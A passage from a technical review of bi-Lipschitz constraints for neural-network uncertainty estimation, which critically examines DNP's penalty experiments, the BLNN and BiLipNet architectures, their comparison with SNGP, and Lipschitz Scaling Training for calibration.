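| Spectral norm regularisation, weight 1 | 1.125 | falls towards 0 | none |
| Orthogonal regularisation | 2.56 | falls towards 1 | rises towards 1 |
| Bi-Lipschitz regularisation, bounds 0.1 and 1.0 | 0.2525 | falls to 1.0 | rises to 0.1 |

The ratio between the two singular values matters more than their size, since a later layer can easily rescale both. Spectral normalisation divides both values by 1.5, so the ratio stays at its original 30. Spectral norm regularisation lowers the ratio somewhat by shrinking only the larger value. The bi-Lipschitz penalty stops acting once the ratio falls to 10, while the orthogonal penalty continues until it reaches 1. Miyato and colleagues objected in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*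 (2018) that setting all singular values to one destroys the information in their differences. The bi-Lipschitz penalty avoids most of this loss by allowing a range of values.

The new penalty is also better at restoring directions that a layer has almost erased. At a singular value of 0.001, the orthogonal penalty has a slope of only 0.004, so it barely pushes the value up. The bi-Lipschitz penalty has a slope of 0.198, about 50 times as large at equal weight. At 0.05, however, the orthogonal penalty has the steeper slope, 0.20 compared with 0.10.

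### What the penalty guarantees for a whole network

The bounds multiply over the layers. VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers, so with the linear layer that follows, h has 14 sets of weights. If all their singular values lie between 0.1 and 1.0, the weights cannot increase any distance, but they could shrink one to as little as 0.1¹⁴ = 10⁻¹⁴ of its original size, and the activations can shrink it further. The lower bound therefore constrains h very little. SNGP's guarantee has the same weakness, and NeurIPS's *Meta Review* (2020) criticised SNGP's Lipschitz bounds as apparently very loose.

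Even this tiny lower bound fails where a layer has fewer outputs than inputs. The last layer of h turns 512 features into 256, so it sends at least 256 independent directions to zero. The penalty can't measure this loss because LOBPCG works on the smaller of the two product matrices, here the 256×256 one, which has no eigenvalues for the lost directions. VGG-16 also reduces an image's 3,072 numbers to 512 features and uses max pooling, so h as a whole can't be bi-Lipschitz.

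Venkataramanan and Denzler don't specify whether the penalty covers VGG-16's convolutions or only the layers after it. If it covers the convolutions through reshaped kernels, as Bansal and colleagues' orthogonal penalties do, it doesn't directly control how they stretch images. *On regularization for a convolutional kernel in neural networks* (2019) makes this criticism of earlier methods and penalises the singular values of the convolution itself instead. If the penalty covers only the layers after VGG-16, most of the feature extractor is unconstrained.

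The claim that DNP preserves distances between images is therefore empirical. The paper illustrates it with a three-layer network on two-dimensional data, where regularised features keep the shape of the data and unregularised features distort it. Venkataramanan and Denzler set both bounds to one for this illustration, which is stricter than in any of their main experiments. They report no measurement of how well the image features preserve distances.

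### DNP against other neural processes

Before comparing penalties, Venkataramanan and Denzler compared DNP with a plain VGG-16 classifier and four other neural processes. The conditional neural process uses a fixed summary of the context set instead of a latent variable. The attentive neural process adds attention without constraining distances, and DSVNP has a global and a local latent variable. All the models use VGG-16 and are trained on CIFAR-10. The three columns before the timings show AUPR for three OOD datasets.

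| Model | Accuracy | ECE | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 92.1% | 0.032 | 0.763 | 0.810 | 0.747 | 3.5 ms |
| Conditional neural process | 89.7% | 0.034 | 0.897 | 0.872 | 0.857 | 3.7 ms |
| Neural process | 90.9% | 0.025 | 0.857 | 0.873 | 0.865 | 6.0 ms |
| Attentive neural process | 90.4% | 0.020 | 0.937 | 0.871 | 0.863 | 8.2 ms |
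| DSVNP | 90.4% | 0.018 | 0.934 | 0.871 | 0.872 | 8.4 ms |
| DNP | 92.0% | 0.011 | 0.971 | 0.906 | 0.900 | 6.7 ms |

DNP had the lowest ECE and the best detection on all three datasets, and was nearly as accurate as the plain classifier. It is faster than the attentive neural process and DSVNP because it doesn't compare the context points with one another. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-100, where DNP's ECE was 0.082, against 0.136 for the plain classifier and 0.103 for the best of the other neural processes. Its AUPR with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data was 0.806, against 0.706 and 0.763.

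The plain classifier is a weak baseline for detection. Its predictions had an average entropy of 0.122 on CIFAR-10 and 0.134 on SVHN, so it was almost as confident on house numbers as on its own test images. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability, from 0 for a certain prediction to 2.30 for an even spread over ten classes. DNP's average entropy on SVHN was 2.28, close to the maximum. Unlike the plain classifier here, a plain Wide ResNet tested by Mukhoti and colleagues separated the same two datasets well.

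### The comparison of penalties

The table below compares versions of DNP that differ only in the penalty. All of them train on CIFAR-10, and the AUPR is for CIFAR-100. Each value is an average over ten runs.

| Penalty | Accuracy | ECE | AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 0.042 | 0.879 |
| Two-sided gradient penalty | 90.9% | 0.032 | 0.889 |
| Orthogonal regularisation | 91.0% | 0.034 | 0.886 |
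| Spectral norm regularisation | 91.4% | 0.015 | 0.897 |
| Bi-Lipschitz regularisation | 92.0% | 0.011 | 0.906 |

Every penalty improved both calibration and detection. The bi-Lipschitz penalty gave the best result on each and reduced accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. The gradient and orthogonal penalties reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point and improved ECE much less. Venkataramanan and Denzler attribute the orthogonal result to the tight constraint, which limits what the network can represent.

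This ranking applies to penalties inside DNP, not to the earlier systems that made the penalties known. DNP doesn't use DUQ's centroids. The spectral row gives results for Yoshida and Miyato's penalty, which has no threshold, on a VGG-16, not for SNGP's combination of normalisation and residual connections. Venkataramanan and Denzler write that spectral normalisation is sufficient in networks with residual connections, and offer their penalty for networks without them. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether someone using a ResNet should switch from spectral normalisation.

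The reported variation between runs is also hard to interpret. Most accuracies carry a margin of ±0.01 percentage points, which the paper doesn't define. That margin equals one image out of 10,000 test images, and networks trained from different random starts usually differ by much more. The ten runs may be repeated tests of one trained network, each with a new sample of context images. If so, the margins leave out variation from training, and we don't know whether the AUPR difference of 0.009 between the top two rows would persist in a second training run.

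### The choice of bounds and penalty weight

Venkataramanan and Denzler tested ten pairs of bounds, again with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

| λ₁ | λ₂ | Accuracy | ECE | AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 89.6% | 0.014 | 0.890 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 91.1% | 0.012 | 0.895 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 92.0% | 0.011 | 0.906 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 91.9% | 0.011 | 0.894 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 92.0% | 0.015 | 0.895 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 91.4% | 0.013 | 0.897 |
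| 0.4 | 1.0 | 90.9% | 0.012 | 0.884 |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 89.6% | 0.017 | 0.889 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 89.9% | 0.027 | 0.891 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 89.9% | 0.031 | 0.887 |

With both bounds at 1.0, the penalty has the same target as orthogonal regularisation, all singular values equal to one, but acts only on the extreme values. The results are close to those of the orthogonal penalty, with an ECE of 0.031 against 0.034 and an AUPR of 0.887 against 0.886. Accuracy is about one percentage point lower, at 89.9% against 91.0%. Because the two penalties are built differently, their agreement is good evidence that the target is too strict for this model, and it supports the paper's explanation for the weak orthogonal result.

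The same table gives little evidence that the lower bound produces the gains. Every value of λ₁ above 0.1 gave lower accuracy, higher ECE and lower AUPR than 0.1 did. A λ₁ of 0.8 would offer a much more meaningful guarantee, since 0.8¹⁴ is about 0.04 while 0.1¹⁴ is 10⁻¹⁴, but its ECE was more than twice as high. Venkataramanan and Denzler don't report the most informative experiment, which would set λ₁ to zero to remove the lower bound and keep everything else. The closest substitute is the spectral norm penalty, which has no lower bound and achieved most of the improvement in ECE, from 0.042 to 0.015. But it also has no threshold, so the remaining difference could come from the lower bound or from leaving spectral norms below 1.0 alone.

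The weight β of the penalty had a large effect too.

| β | Accuracy | ECE | AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.1% | 0.042 | 0.879 |
| 0.1 | 92.0% | 0.023 | 0.881 |
| 0.2 | 91.9% | 0.019 | 0.896 |
| 0.5 | 92.0% | 0.011 | 0.906 |
| 0.7 | 90.6% | 0.011 | 0.904 |
| 1.0 | 90.6% | 0.012 | 0.904 |

Venkataramanan and Denzler chose β by hand, and their settings for the main comparison are the best ones in these two tables. They report no such search for the strengths of the other three penalties. This matters because tuning affects the results as much as the choice of method does. With β at 0.1 or 0.2, the bi-Lipschitz penalty had a higher ECE and a lower AUPR than the spectral norm penalty. Of the ten pairs of bounds, only the chosen one had a clearly higher AUPR than the spectral norm penalty's 0.897, while six had a lower ECE than its 0.015. The advantage in calibration therefore depends less on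 the exact bounds than the advantage in detection does.

The peak in AUPR is also suspiciously narrow. Moving λ₂ from 1.0 to either 0.8 or 1.2 lowers AUPR by about 0.011, while moving it from 1.2 to 1.4 changes almost nothing. A smooth effect of the bound probably wouldn't produce this pattern, so the peak may be partly due to chance, which the search then selected for.

The other methods might do considerably better with better settings. DUQ's gradient penalty was very sensitive to its weight, and Bansal and colleagues got their best accuracy by phasing out the orthogonal penalty during training. A fixed penalty weight may explain part of the accuracy loss in the orthogonal version of DNP.

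### Where the gains come from

With CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, the neural process architecture accounts for about 70% of the improvement in detection. The AUPR rises from 0.810 for the plain classifier to 0.879 for DNP without the penalty, and to 0.906 with it. Consistent with this, the other neural processes all scored between 0.871 and 0.873 without any Lipschitz constraint.

The penalty accounts for all of DNP's improvement in calibration. Without it, DNP had an ECE of 0.042, higher than the plain classifier's 0.032 and higher than that of every other neural process. Adding the local path without a constraint seems to have made calibration worse, and the penalty more than offset this.

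Temperature scaling might have achieved much of the same improvement with almost no extra computation, but Venkataramanan and Denzler didn't apply it to any of the models. An upper bound on stretching can lower a network's confidence much as a higher temperature does. DNP was less confident than the plain classifier, with an average entropy on CIFAR-10 of 0.209 compared with 0.122. They don't report average confidence for the versions with different penalties, so we can't tell how much of the difference in ECE a single temperature would remove.

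The paper also reports results for DNP with only one of its two paths. With only the global path, accuracy was 90.4% and ECE was 0.046. With only the local path, accuracy was 91.1% and ECE was 0.016, close to the full model's 92.0% and 0.011. AUPR was 0.906 in all three cases. The local path therefore accounts for the good calibration but does not improve detection, although it is meant to make uncertainty depend on distance.

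In the full model, the decoder receives the regularised features u_t as well as the two latent variables, but the paper doesn't specify whether the version with only the global path kept u_t. It probably did, because an ordinary neural process also has a global latent variable and no local one, and its AUPR was only 0.873. If so, the penalty helps detection by improving the decoder's input, and attention over distances is unnecessary for this. Otherwise, a model without any distance-preserving part detects unfamiliar images as well as the full DNP.

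Another test supports the same conclusion. When Venkataramanan and Denzler increased the number of context images at test time from 50 to 500, the AUPR rose only from 0.905 to 0.906, and accuracy hardly changed. A detector that relied on distances to known examples should benefit from ten times as many of them, particularly when the smaller set has only 50 images for ten classes.

When Venkataramanan and Denzler replaced distance-based attention with dot-product attention, which depends on the direction and length of the feature vectors rather than the distance between them, accuracy fell to 91.1%, ECE rose to 0.018 and AUPR fell to 0.896. This is hard to reconcile with the test of the separate paths, because changing the form of attention lowered AUPR more than removing the local path did.

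The size of the feature vectors mattered about as much as the penalty. With 128 features and a 128-dimensional latent variable, accuracy was 88.8% and AUPR 0.878, compared with 92.0% and 0.906 for the chosen sizes of 256 and 512. Keeping all 512 of VGG-16's features avoids the loss of dimensions in the last layer, but it did not improve the results. Accuracy and AUPR were slightly lower, at 91.4% and 0.901, and ECE was the same at 0.011.

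### Regression

The theory fits the regression experiments better, because none of the three layers of h reduces the dimension there. In the simplest case, h maps a single input to 64 features and keeps 64 in the remaining layers. With λ₁ = 0.1, the three weight matrices together shrink distances by a factor of at most 1000, ignoring the activations, which gives a weak but nonzero lower bound.

Venkataramanan and Denzler first trained the models on random curves from Gaussian processes with three kernels, which give smooth, rougher and periodic functions. Each model saw between 3 and 50 points of a curve and predicted others. DNP had the highest log-likelihood on all three kinds of curve. Log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability density that a model assigns to the true values, so higher is better. On the smooth curves, DNP scored 0.696 and the next best model scored 0.609. DNP's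 ECE was the lowest on the smooth and periodic curves, but the attentive neural process had a lower ECE on the rougher ones (0.078, compared with 0.083 for DNP). The ECE of many models varied by 0.03 or more between runs, so most of these differences in calibration are too small to rank the models.

In plots of individual curves, DNP's uncertainty generally grew outside the training input range of −2 to 2, while that of the attentive neural process often stayed too low. DNP was also sometimes overconfident, which Venkataramanan and Denzler attribute to the constraint being approximate.

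In a harder test, the models learned from simulations of predator and prey populations and then predicted real historical numbers of hares and lynxes around Hudson's Bay. On simulated data, DNP's log-likelihood was 1.71, slightly above the next best model's 1.61. All the models did much worse on the real data, but DNP's log-likelihood fell the least, to −2.97. The next best model on the real data, DSVNP, scored −4.90.

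DNP again had the lowest ECE on three datasets with many outputs. The largest improvement was on SCM20D, a set of supply-chain records, where its ECE was 0.088 and that of the next best model, an exact Gaussian process, was 0.109. On measurements of river water, the difference was only 0.003, and the attentive neural process made more accurate predictions. DNP's predictions may not be very useful, however. On SARCOS, which concerns the forces in a robot arm, its mean squared error was 0.886. Venkataramanan and Denzler rescaled every variable to a variance of one, and if this included the outputs, a model that always predicts the average would have an error of about 1. A model whose predictions stay close to the average can achieve a low ECE more easily.

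These experiments compare DNP with other models, so they don't isolate the effect of the penalty. Venkataramanan and Denzler isolated it in one further experiment by adding the penalty to two existing convolutional neural processes, the deterministic ConvCNP and the latent-variable ConvNP.

| Curves | Model | Log-likelihood without penalty | With penalty | ECE without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
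| Smooth | ConvCNP | 0.496 | 0.507 | 0.118 | 0.086 |
| Smooth | ConvNP | 0.609 | 0.702 | 0.190 | 0.073 |
| Rougher | ConvCNP | 0.329 | 0.400 | 0.098 | 0.081 |
| Rougher | ConvNP | 0.313 | 0.462 | 0.137 | 0.093 |
| Periodic | ConvCNP | 0.335 | 0.399 | 0.106 | 0.082 |
| Periodic | ConvNP | 0.431 | 0.515 | 0.117 | 0.098 |

Both measures improved in all six cases. Several of the differences in ECE are smaller than the variation between runs, but six improvements out of six are unlikely to be chance. The penalty also made ConvNP's calibration on the smooth curves more consistent, as the margin on its ECE fell from ±0.074 to ±0.018. The benefit therefore doesn't depend on DNP's attention over distances. But neither model was trained with any other penalty, so limiting only the largest singular value, or even ordinary weight decay, might have helped just as much.

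## Networks with bi-Lipschitz bounds built in: BLNN and BiLipNet

A penalty pushes a network towards satisfying a bound but doesn't guarantee that the trained network will. A network can instead be built so that the bound holds for any weights and any input, including inputs far from the training data. Brau and colleagues draw the same distinction for robustness. Heavy data augmentation can make a classifier hard to fool, but it provides no proof that small changes to an input will leave the prediction unchanged.

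SNGP's residual blocks have guaranteed bi-Lipschitz bounds when c is below one, but these bounds are very loose. Two networks from 2024, BLNN and BiLipNet, are designed to have guaranteed bounds tight enough to be useful.

### Why layer-by-layer bounds are loose

*A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (Kinoshita and Toyoizumi, 2024) illustrates the problem with two diagonal matrices, one with entries 100 and 0.01 and the other with 0.01 and 100. Applied in turn, they leave every vector unchanged, so both true constants are 1. The product rule gives an upper factor of 10,000 and a lower factor of 0.0001, as if both matrices stretched the same direction.

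If each layer has to stay within its own limit, the bound on the whole network is loose, and the trained network usually can't reach the limit that the designer meant to allow. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi trained networks to fit the line y = 50x under different upper bounds. A network with spectral normalisation fitted the line only once the bound was about 100, twice the slope it needed, while BLNN fitted it at 50.

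### BLNN: two constants for the whole map

The bi-Lipschitz neural network (BLNN) of Kinoshita and Toyoizumi has two settings, α and β. The finished map stretches distances by at least α and at most α + β, however many layers it has. For an input x, it works as follows:

1. An ordinary-looking network G takes a vector y and returns one number. Its activations are convex and never decrease, and the weights between its hidden layers are never negative, which makes G a convex (bowl-shaped) function of y.
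2. BLNN adds a quadratic term to get F(y) = G(y) + ‖y‖²/(2β), which curves upwards by at least 1/β in every direction.
3. It searches for the vector y* that maximises ⟨y, x⟩ − F(y), where ⟨y, x⟩ is the inner product. This operation is called the Legendre–Fenchel transform.
4. The output is y* + αx.

At the maximum, the gradient of F equals x, so the map from x to y* is the inverse of that gradient. The gradient stretches every distance by a factor of at least 1/β, so its inverse stretches distances by a factor of at most β. Convexity also ensures that y* never moves against a change in x. It therefore can't cancel the term αx, and the lower factor is at least α.

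For example, let x be a single number and G(y) = g·y²/2, where g is a weight that can't be negative. Then y* = x/(g + 1/β). With α = 1 and β = 3, the output is 4x when g = 0 and 1.75x when g = 1, and it approaches x as g grows. Training can set the slope to any value above 1 and up to 4.

The search in step 3 adds a lot of computation and memory use to BLNN. The search has a single optimum, which Kinoshita and Toyoizumi find by gradient descent, starting from the solution of the previous training epoch. For the backward pass, they derive a formula that needs only the final y*, so training doesn't have to store every step of the search. This cuts computation about tenfold and memory about a hundredfold, but an iteration still takes roughly ten times as much computation as in a plain network. The search also has to stop before it fully converges, so the guarantee is approximate in practice.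 They prove that the upper factor approaches its intended value as the search continues, but have no such proof for the lower factor.

A BLNN can represent only gradients of convex functions, so it can't represent rotations or y = −x. A residual block with c below one can't represent y = −x either. Stacking several BLNNs extends the range of functions they can represent, but then the bounds multiply again.

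### BiLipNet: certifying several layers together

Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester (2024), in *Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Łojasiewicz Networks*, build BiLipNet from larger blocks, each with a certificate that covers all its hidden layers at once. A block computes

z_k = σ(W_k z_{k−1} + U_k x + b_k), with z₀ = 0, and y = μx + Σ_k Y_k z_k + b_y,

where σ is the activation and the sum runs over the hidden layers. Every hidden layer receives the input x directly and contributes directly to the output.

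The certificate relies on the fact that the slope of ReLU and similar activations is always between 0 and 1. Kuang and colleagues show how this helps with a difference of two neurons, such as ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x). Adding the two constants gives a bound of 5. But the slope of neither neuron can be negative, so the difference can't be steeper than 3. (Its true constant is 1.)

To write the condition for a whole block, Wang and colleagues collect the matrices of all its layers into W, U and Y. The block stretches distances by at least μ and at most ν if some diagonal matrix Λ with positive entries satisfies

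Y = UᵀΛ and 2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ ⪰ (2/(ν − μ))·YᵀY.

The symbol ⪰ means that the left side minus the right side has no negative eigenvalues. With one hidden neuron, U = 2 and Λ = 0.5, the condition requires Y = 1 and ν − μ of at least 2. The neuron then adds σ(2x), whose slope is between 0 and 2, so it can't cancel the slope of μx.

Checking such a condition during training would be slow for a large network. Wang and colleagues avoid this by computing the weights from unconstrained matrices. They use the Cayley transform, which turns any matrix into one with perpendicular columns of length one. For a square matrix G, it is (I + Z)⁻¹(I − Z) with Z = Gᵀ − G. Further multiplications produce weights that always satisfy the condition, and this method can produce every set of weights that does. Ordinary gradient descent on the unconstrained matrices is therefore enough to train the network.

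BiLipNet alternates these blocks with orthogonal layers, which preserve distances and allow rotations that a single block can't represent. The bounds of successive blocks still multiply, but each block can contain many hidden layers, so there are fewer bounds to multiply. Unlike BLNN, BiLipNet needs no search to compute its output. However, it needs about 1.5 times as many parameters as a spectrally normalised network of the same width and depth, and its convolutions use more memory.

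The certificate is still loose in some cases. Kuang and colleagues point out that certificates of this type don't depend on the biases, so they have to hold for the worst ones. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, which has a slope of 1 everywhere. With biases of 1, it becomes ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(1 − x), which has a slope of 2 between −1 and 1. The certified upper bound on the slope therefore has to be at least 2 in both cases.

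### A test of tightness

Kinoshita and Toyoizumi compared the two networks and several others on a function of one variable that jumps by 1 at zero. The best fit under an upper bound L on the slope has slope L at the jump, so a network with a tight bound should reach that slope. The table gives each network's steepest slope as a percentage of L, averaged over five runs.

| Network | L = 2 | L = 5 | L = 10 | L = 50 |
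|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | 97% | 80% | 69% | 33% |
| Orthogonal layers | 99% | 75% | 49% | 15% |
| BiLipNet | 100% | 98% | 59% | 7% |
| BLNN | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

BLNN reached its upper bound in every test, while BiLipNet fell further short than spectrally normalised networks at the two larger bounds. But in a similar test with an upper bound of 10, Wang and colleagues found that BiLipNet came much closer to the bound than spectrally normalised networks did.

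Differences in set-up probably explain the disagreement. Wang and colleagues used eight hidden layers and 15,800 parameters, while Kinoshita and Toyoizumi used two layers and 5,000 parameters. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi also gave BiLipNet an upper bound of 1 and multiplied its input by L, although BiLipNet can take L as its bound directly. One-dimensional tests also favour BLNN because every increasing function of one variable is the derivative of a convex function, so BLNN's main restriction matters only in higher dimensions.

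### DUQ with a built-in bound

To test BLNN on uncertainty, Kinoshita and Toyoizumi removed DUQ's gradient penalty and replaced its feature extractor with a BLNN. On two moons, a larger α made the region of high certainty fit more closely around the training data. They chose the largest α that still gave the highest accuracy, which requires no out-of-distribution data. This gave α = 2 and β = 4, with an accuracy of 99.5%.

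Accuracy is sensitive to the choice of α and β. With α = 2 and β = 5, it fell to 51.8%, about the level of guessing. Every function that satisfies the narrower bounds also satisfies the wider ones, so the network could represent a good solution, but training failed to find it. With α = 5, accuracy was close to 50% for every β, and the model was uncertain almost everywhere.

They then trained on FashionMNIST, at full size and reduced to 14 by 14 pixels, and tested detection of MNIST digits and NotMNIST letters. The last two columns give AUROC, averaged over five runs.

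| Image size | Model | Accuracy | MNIST | NotMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28 | DUQ | 88.9% | 0.862 | 0.900 |
| 28 × 28 | DUQ with BLNN | 89.9% | 0.896 | 0.964 |
| 14 × 14 | DUQ | 85.6% | 0.870 | 0.852 |
| 14 × 14 | DUQ with BLNN | 86.0% | 0.876 | 0.960 |

BLNN clearly improved detection of NotMNIST. On MNIST, the gains were no larger than the variation between DUQ's runs, though BLNN's results varied much less.

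The full-size model's gain must come from the upper bound or the different architecture, because the model had no guaranteed lower bound. It used α = 0 and β = 3, and it kept only 50 of BLNN's 784 outputs, which collapses many directions whatever α is. The smaller version used α = 0.2 and β = 0.4 and increased the number of dimensions from 196 to 256, so its feature extractor had a positive lower bound. But DUQ's output layer reduced the 256 features to 100 for each class before measuring distances.

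The baseline is also weak. Both models here are small and have no convolutions, and the convolutional DUQ of van Amersfoort and colleagues did better than either on MNIST, even without a gradient penalty. On NotMNIST, however, BLNN scored 0.964, above their best of 0.946.

For CIFAR-10, Kinoshita and Toyoizumi put a convolutional BLNN in front of an ordinary DUQ network. The AUROC on SVHN rose from 0.83 to 0.89, while accuracy barely changed, at about 93%. Van Amersfoort and colleagues had reported a higher AUROC, 0.927, for DUQ alone. It is unclear why the BLNN helped, since a bi-Lipschitz first stage can't prevent feature collapse in the layers after it. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi didn't measure ECE in any of these experiments. They also tried BiLipNet inside DUQ but found no settings that made it competitive.

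### SNGP at equal certified bounds

Wang and colleagues replaced SNGP's residual blocks with BiLipNet and gave both networks the same bi-Lipschitz bounds. In the two-moons experiment, SNGP had three residual blocks, so its bounds were (1 − c)³ and (1 + c)³. With c = 0.1, these bounds limited every stretching factor in both networks to between 0.729 and 1.331. Both networks had about 233,000 parameters.

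At these bounds, BiLipNet fully separated the training data from a cluster of out-of-distribution points, but SNGP didn't. BiLipNet's uncertainty looked much like that of SNGP with c = 0.9, where the bounds are 0.001 and 6.859. BiLipNet's tighter certificate therefore let it use more of the freedom allowed by the same nominal bound. The evidence is visual and covers a single out-of-distribution cluster, but it fits the theory well. The network first maps the two inputs to 128 dimensions, so it doesn't lose any dimensions.

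For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each of three components had a lower bound of (1 − c)⁴ and an upper bound of (1 + c)⁴. The ratio in the table is one component's upper bound divided by its lower bound. Wang and colleagues removed batch normalisation from SNGP because it can break the guarantee. All results are averages over five runs.

| c | Ratio | Model | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | ECE, CIFAR-10 | ECE, damaged CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | ECE, CIFAR-100 |
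|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 19 | SNGP | 62.7% | 0.069 | 0.065 | 26.5% | 0.101 |
| 0.35 | 19 | BiLipNet | 84.5% | 0.010 | 0.052 | 54.4% | 0.194 |
| 0.65 | 494 | SNGP | 72.5% | 0.058 | 0.078 | 33.0% | 0.117 |
| 0.65 | 494 | BiLipNet | 86.7% | 0.015 | 0.047 | 55.2% | 0.225 |
| 0.95 | 2.3 million | SNGP | 76.7% | 0.057 | 0.079 | 36.9% | 0.131 |
| 0.95 | 2.3 million | BiLipNet | 86.2% | 0.020 | 0.052 | 51.0% | 0.230 |

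BiLipNet was far more accurate at every bound. Even with a ratio of 19, it beat SNGP with a ratio of 2.3 million. Part of the gap may come from the lack of batch normalisation, which makes deep residual networks easier to train, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bound's tightness.

BiLipNet had a much lower expected calibration error (ECE) than SNGP on CIFAR-10, but its ECE on CIFAR-100 was nearly twice as high as SNGP's. Wang and colleagues understate the CIFAR-100 difference by calling it slight.

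For practical use, the more relevant comparison is with SNGP as people normally train it. With batch normalisation and c = 0.95, SNGP has no guarantee, but it reached 72.3% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with an ECE of 0.071. BiLipNet's best accuracy was 55.2%, with an ECE of 0.225. On damaged CIFAR-10 images with c = 0.65, both networks classified about 72% to 73% correctly, but BiLipNet was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.047 compared with 0.116 for SNGP with batch normalisation. On damaged CIFAR-100 images, BiLipNet was worse on both measures.

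Wang and colleagues report no OOD detection results for images, although distance preservation is supposed to help most with that task. They also narrowed SNGP to about 14 million parameters so that a BiLipNet of the same size would fit on one graphics card. Neither BLNN nor BiLipNet has been shown to work for uncertainty estimation on a dataset as large as ImageNet.

### Equal dimensions, and the follow-up work

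Both guarantees require a map with as many outputs as inputs. In BiLipNet's image version, the bounds therefore hold only within each component, and any reduction in size has to happen outside the components. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi handle a change of dimension by joining two BLNNs with a matrix that drops or adds coordinates. This preserves both bounds if the dimension grows, but only the upper bound if it shrinks. Even without any reduction, multiplying the bounds of BiLipNet's three components would give a lower bound of 0.006 and an upper bound of 37 at c = 0.35. At c = 0.65, the lower bound would be about 0.000003.

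The follow-up work of 2025 and 2026 is mostly in control and robotics, where a system's state often has few dimensions and the network doesn't need to reduce them. *Robustly Invertible Nonlinear Dynamics and the BiLipREN* (2025) and its 2026 successor with the same main title extend built-in bounds to systems that change over time. *Goal-Conditioned Neural ODEs with Guaranteed Safety and Stability* (2026) uses BiLipNet with trainable bounds to plan robot motion. The ratio of the bounds limits how far a path can deviate from a straight line. The paper describes BiLipNet's bounds as the tightest its authors know of, which is hard to reconcile with BLNN's results in one dimension.

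Other researchers use BiLipNet because it is invertible. If G is a BiLipNet, then ½‖G(x)‖² has exactly one minimum, at the input that G maps to zero. *LOInK* (2026) uses this property for inverse kinematics, the problem of finding joint positions that put a robot's hand in a given place. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses a similar function to measure how far a system is from its resting state, and the two Lipschitz constants bound that measure from below and above. There seem to be no newer tests of BLNN or BiLipNet on calibration or OOD detection.

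## How the upper bound sets confidence and accuracy: Lipschitz Scaling Training

The upper Lipschitz bound limits how much a classifier's logits can differ between two inputs, and so limits how confident the classifier can be. A regulariser that lowers this bound can therefore change ECE even if it does nothing to preserve distances. Chiron and colleagues studied this effect and used it to build Lipschitz Scaling Training (LiST), which adjusts the upper bound during training until the network is calibrated.

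### Why the bound affects confidence

Choosing a temperature for a trained network amounts to rescaling its Lipschitz constant, because temperature scaling divides both the logits and the constant by T.

A low upper bound L on the Lipschitz constant forces a network to be under-confident. Suppose the network correctly classifies two images of different classes at distance d. The margin, the gap between the logits of the two classes, must change sign from one image to the other, but it can change by at most √2·L·d. If the margin is the same size at both images, it is therefore at most L·d/√2. With two classes, d = 1 and L = 1, the margin is at most 0.71 and the confidence at most 0.67, even if the network is always right. With L = 10, the margin can reach 7.1 and the confidence 0.999.

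A high bound allows a network to be over-confident, and ordinary training tends to make it so. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the logits grow, even after the network classifies every training example correctly. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2022), in *Pay attention to your loss*, prove that if the training loss approaches zero, the Lipschitz constant grows without limit and the predicted probabilities approach 0 or 1. In their simplest example, the model multiplies its input by a weight, and each input, −1 or 1, is its own label. A weight of 1 gives a loss of 0.31, a weight of 5 gives 0.007, and larger weights reduce the loss further. They also trained an ordinary convolutional network on MNIST digits. The spectral norm of its weights grew fivefold over 25 epochs, while its accuracy stayed at about 99%. Such a network still misclassifies some new images, so near-certain predictions are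 over-confident.

### Scaling during training and after it

Chiron and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with fixed upper bounds from 1 to 128. They report a signed calibration error, which is average confidence minus accuracy, so the average confidence in the table is their accuracy plus this error.

| L | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 40.1% | 0.230 |
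| 4 | 78.2% | 64.7% | 0.135 |
| 16 | 85.5% | 82.3% | 0.032 |
| 32 | 86.7% | 88.2% | 0.016 |
| 128 | 88.6% | 94.1% | 0.055 |

Calibration was best near L = 32. Chiron and colleagues then multiplied the logits of the trained L = 1 network by different factors. This network was best calibrated at a factor of only about 1.85, which corresponds to T = 0.54.

The two numbers differ because a bound applied during training also changes what the network learns. Multiplying the logits after training doesn't change any predicted class, so the network with L = 1 stays at 63.1% accuracy, and its confidence only has to rise to about that level for it to be calibrated. The network trained at L = 32 learned better features and reaches 86.7% accuracy, so it must be much more confident to be calibrated, which requires larger logits.

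Because of this difference, the best factor for a trained network is not the right bound for training a new one. The best factor for the network trained at L = 1 was 1.85, but a new network trained with that bound would be more accurate and would again be under-confident. Even at L = 4, average confidence was 13 percentage points below accuracy.

### How LiST finds the bound

LiST starts at L = 1 and sets aside 10% of the training data to measure calibration. It repeats three steps:

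1. Train for one epoch under the current bound L.
2. Find the temperature T* that gives the lowest cross-entropy on the held-out data.
3. Replace L with L/T* and rescale the layers to satisfy the new bound.

If L = 40 and T* = 1.25, the network is over-confident and the bound falls to 32. A T* below one raises the bound. At T* = 1 the bound stops changing, and the network needs no temperature scaling. The network's orthogonal layers share the bound equally over 18 factors. At L = 34.7, the value LiST reached on CIFAR-10, each layer can stretch distances by a factor of about 1.22.

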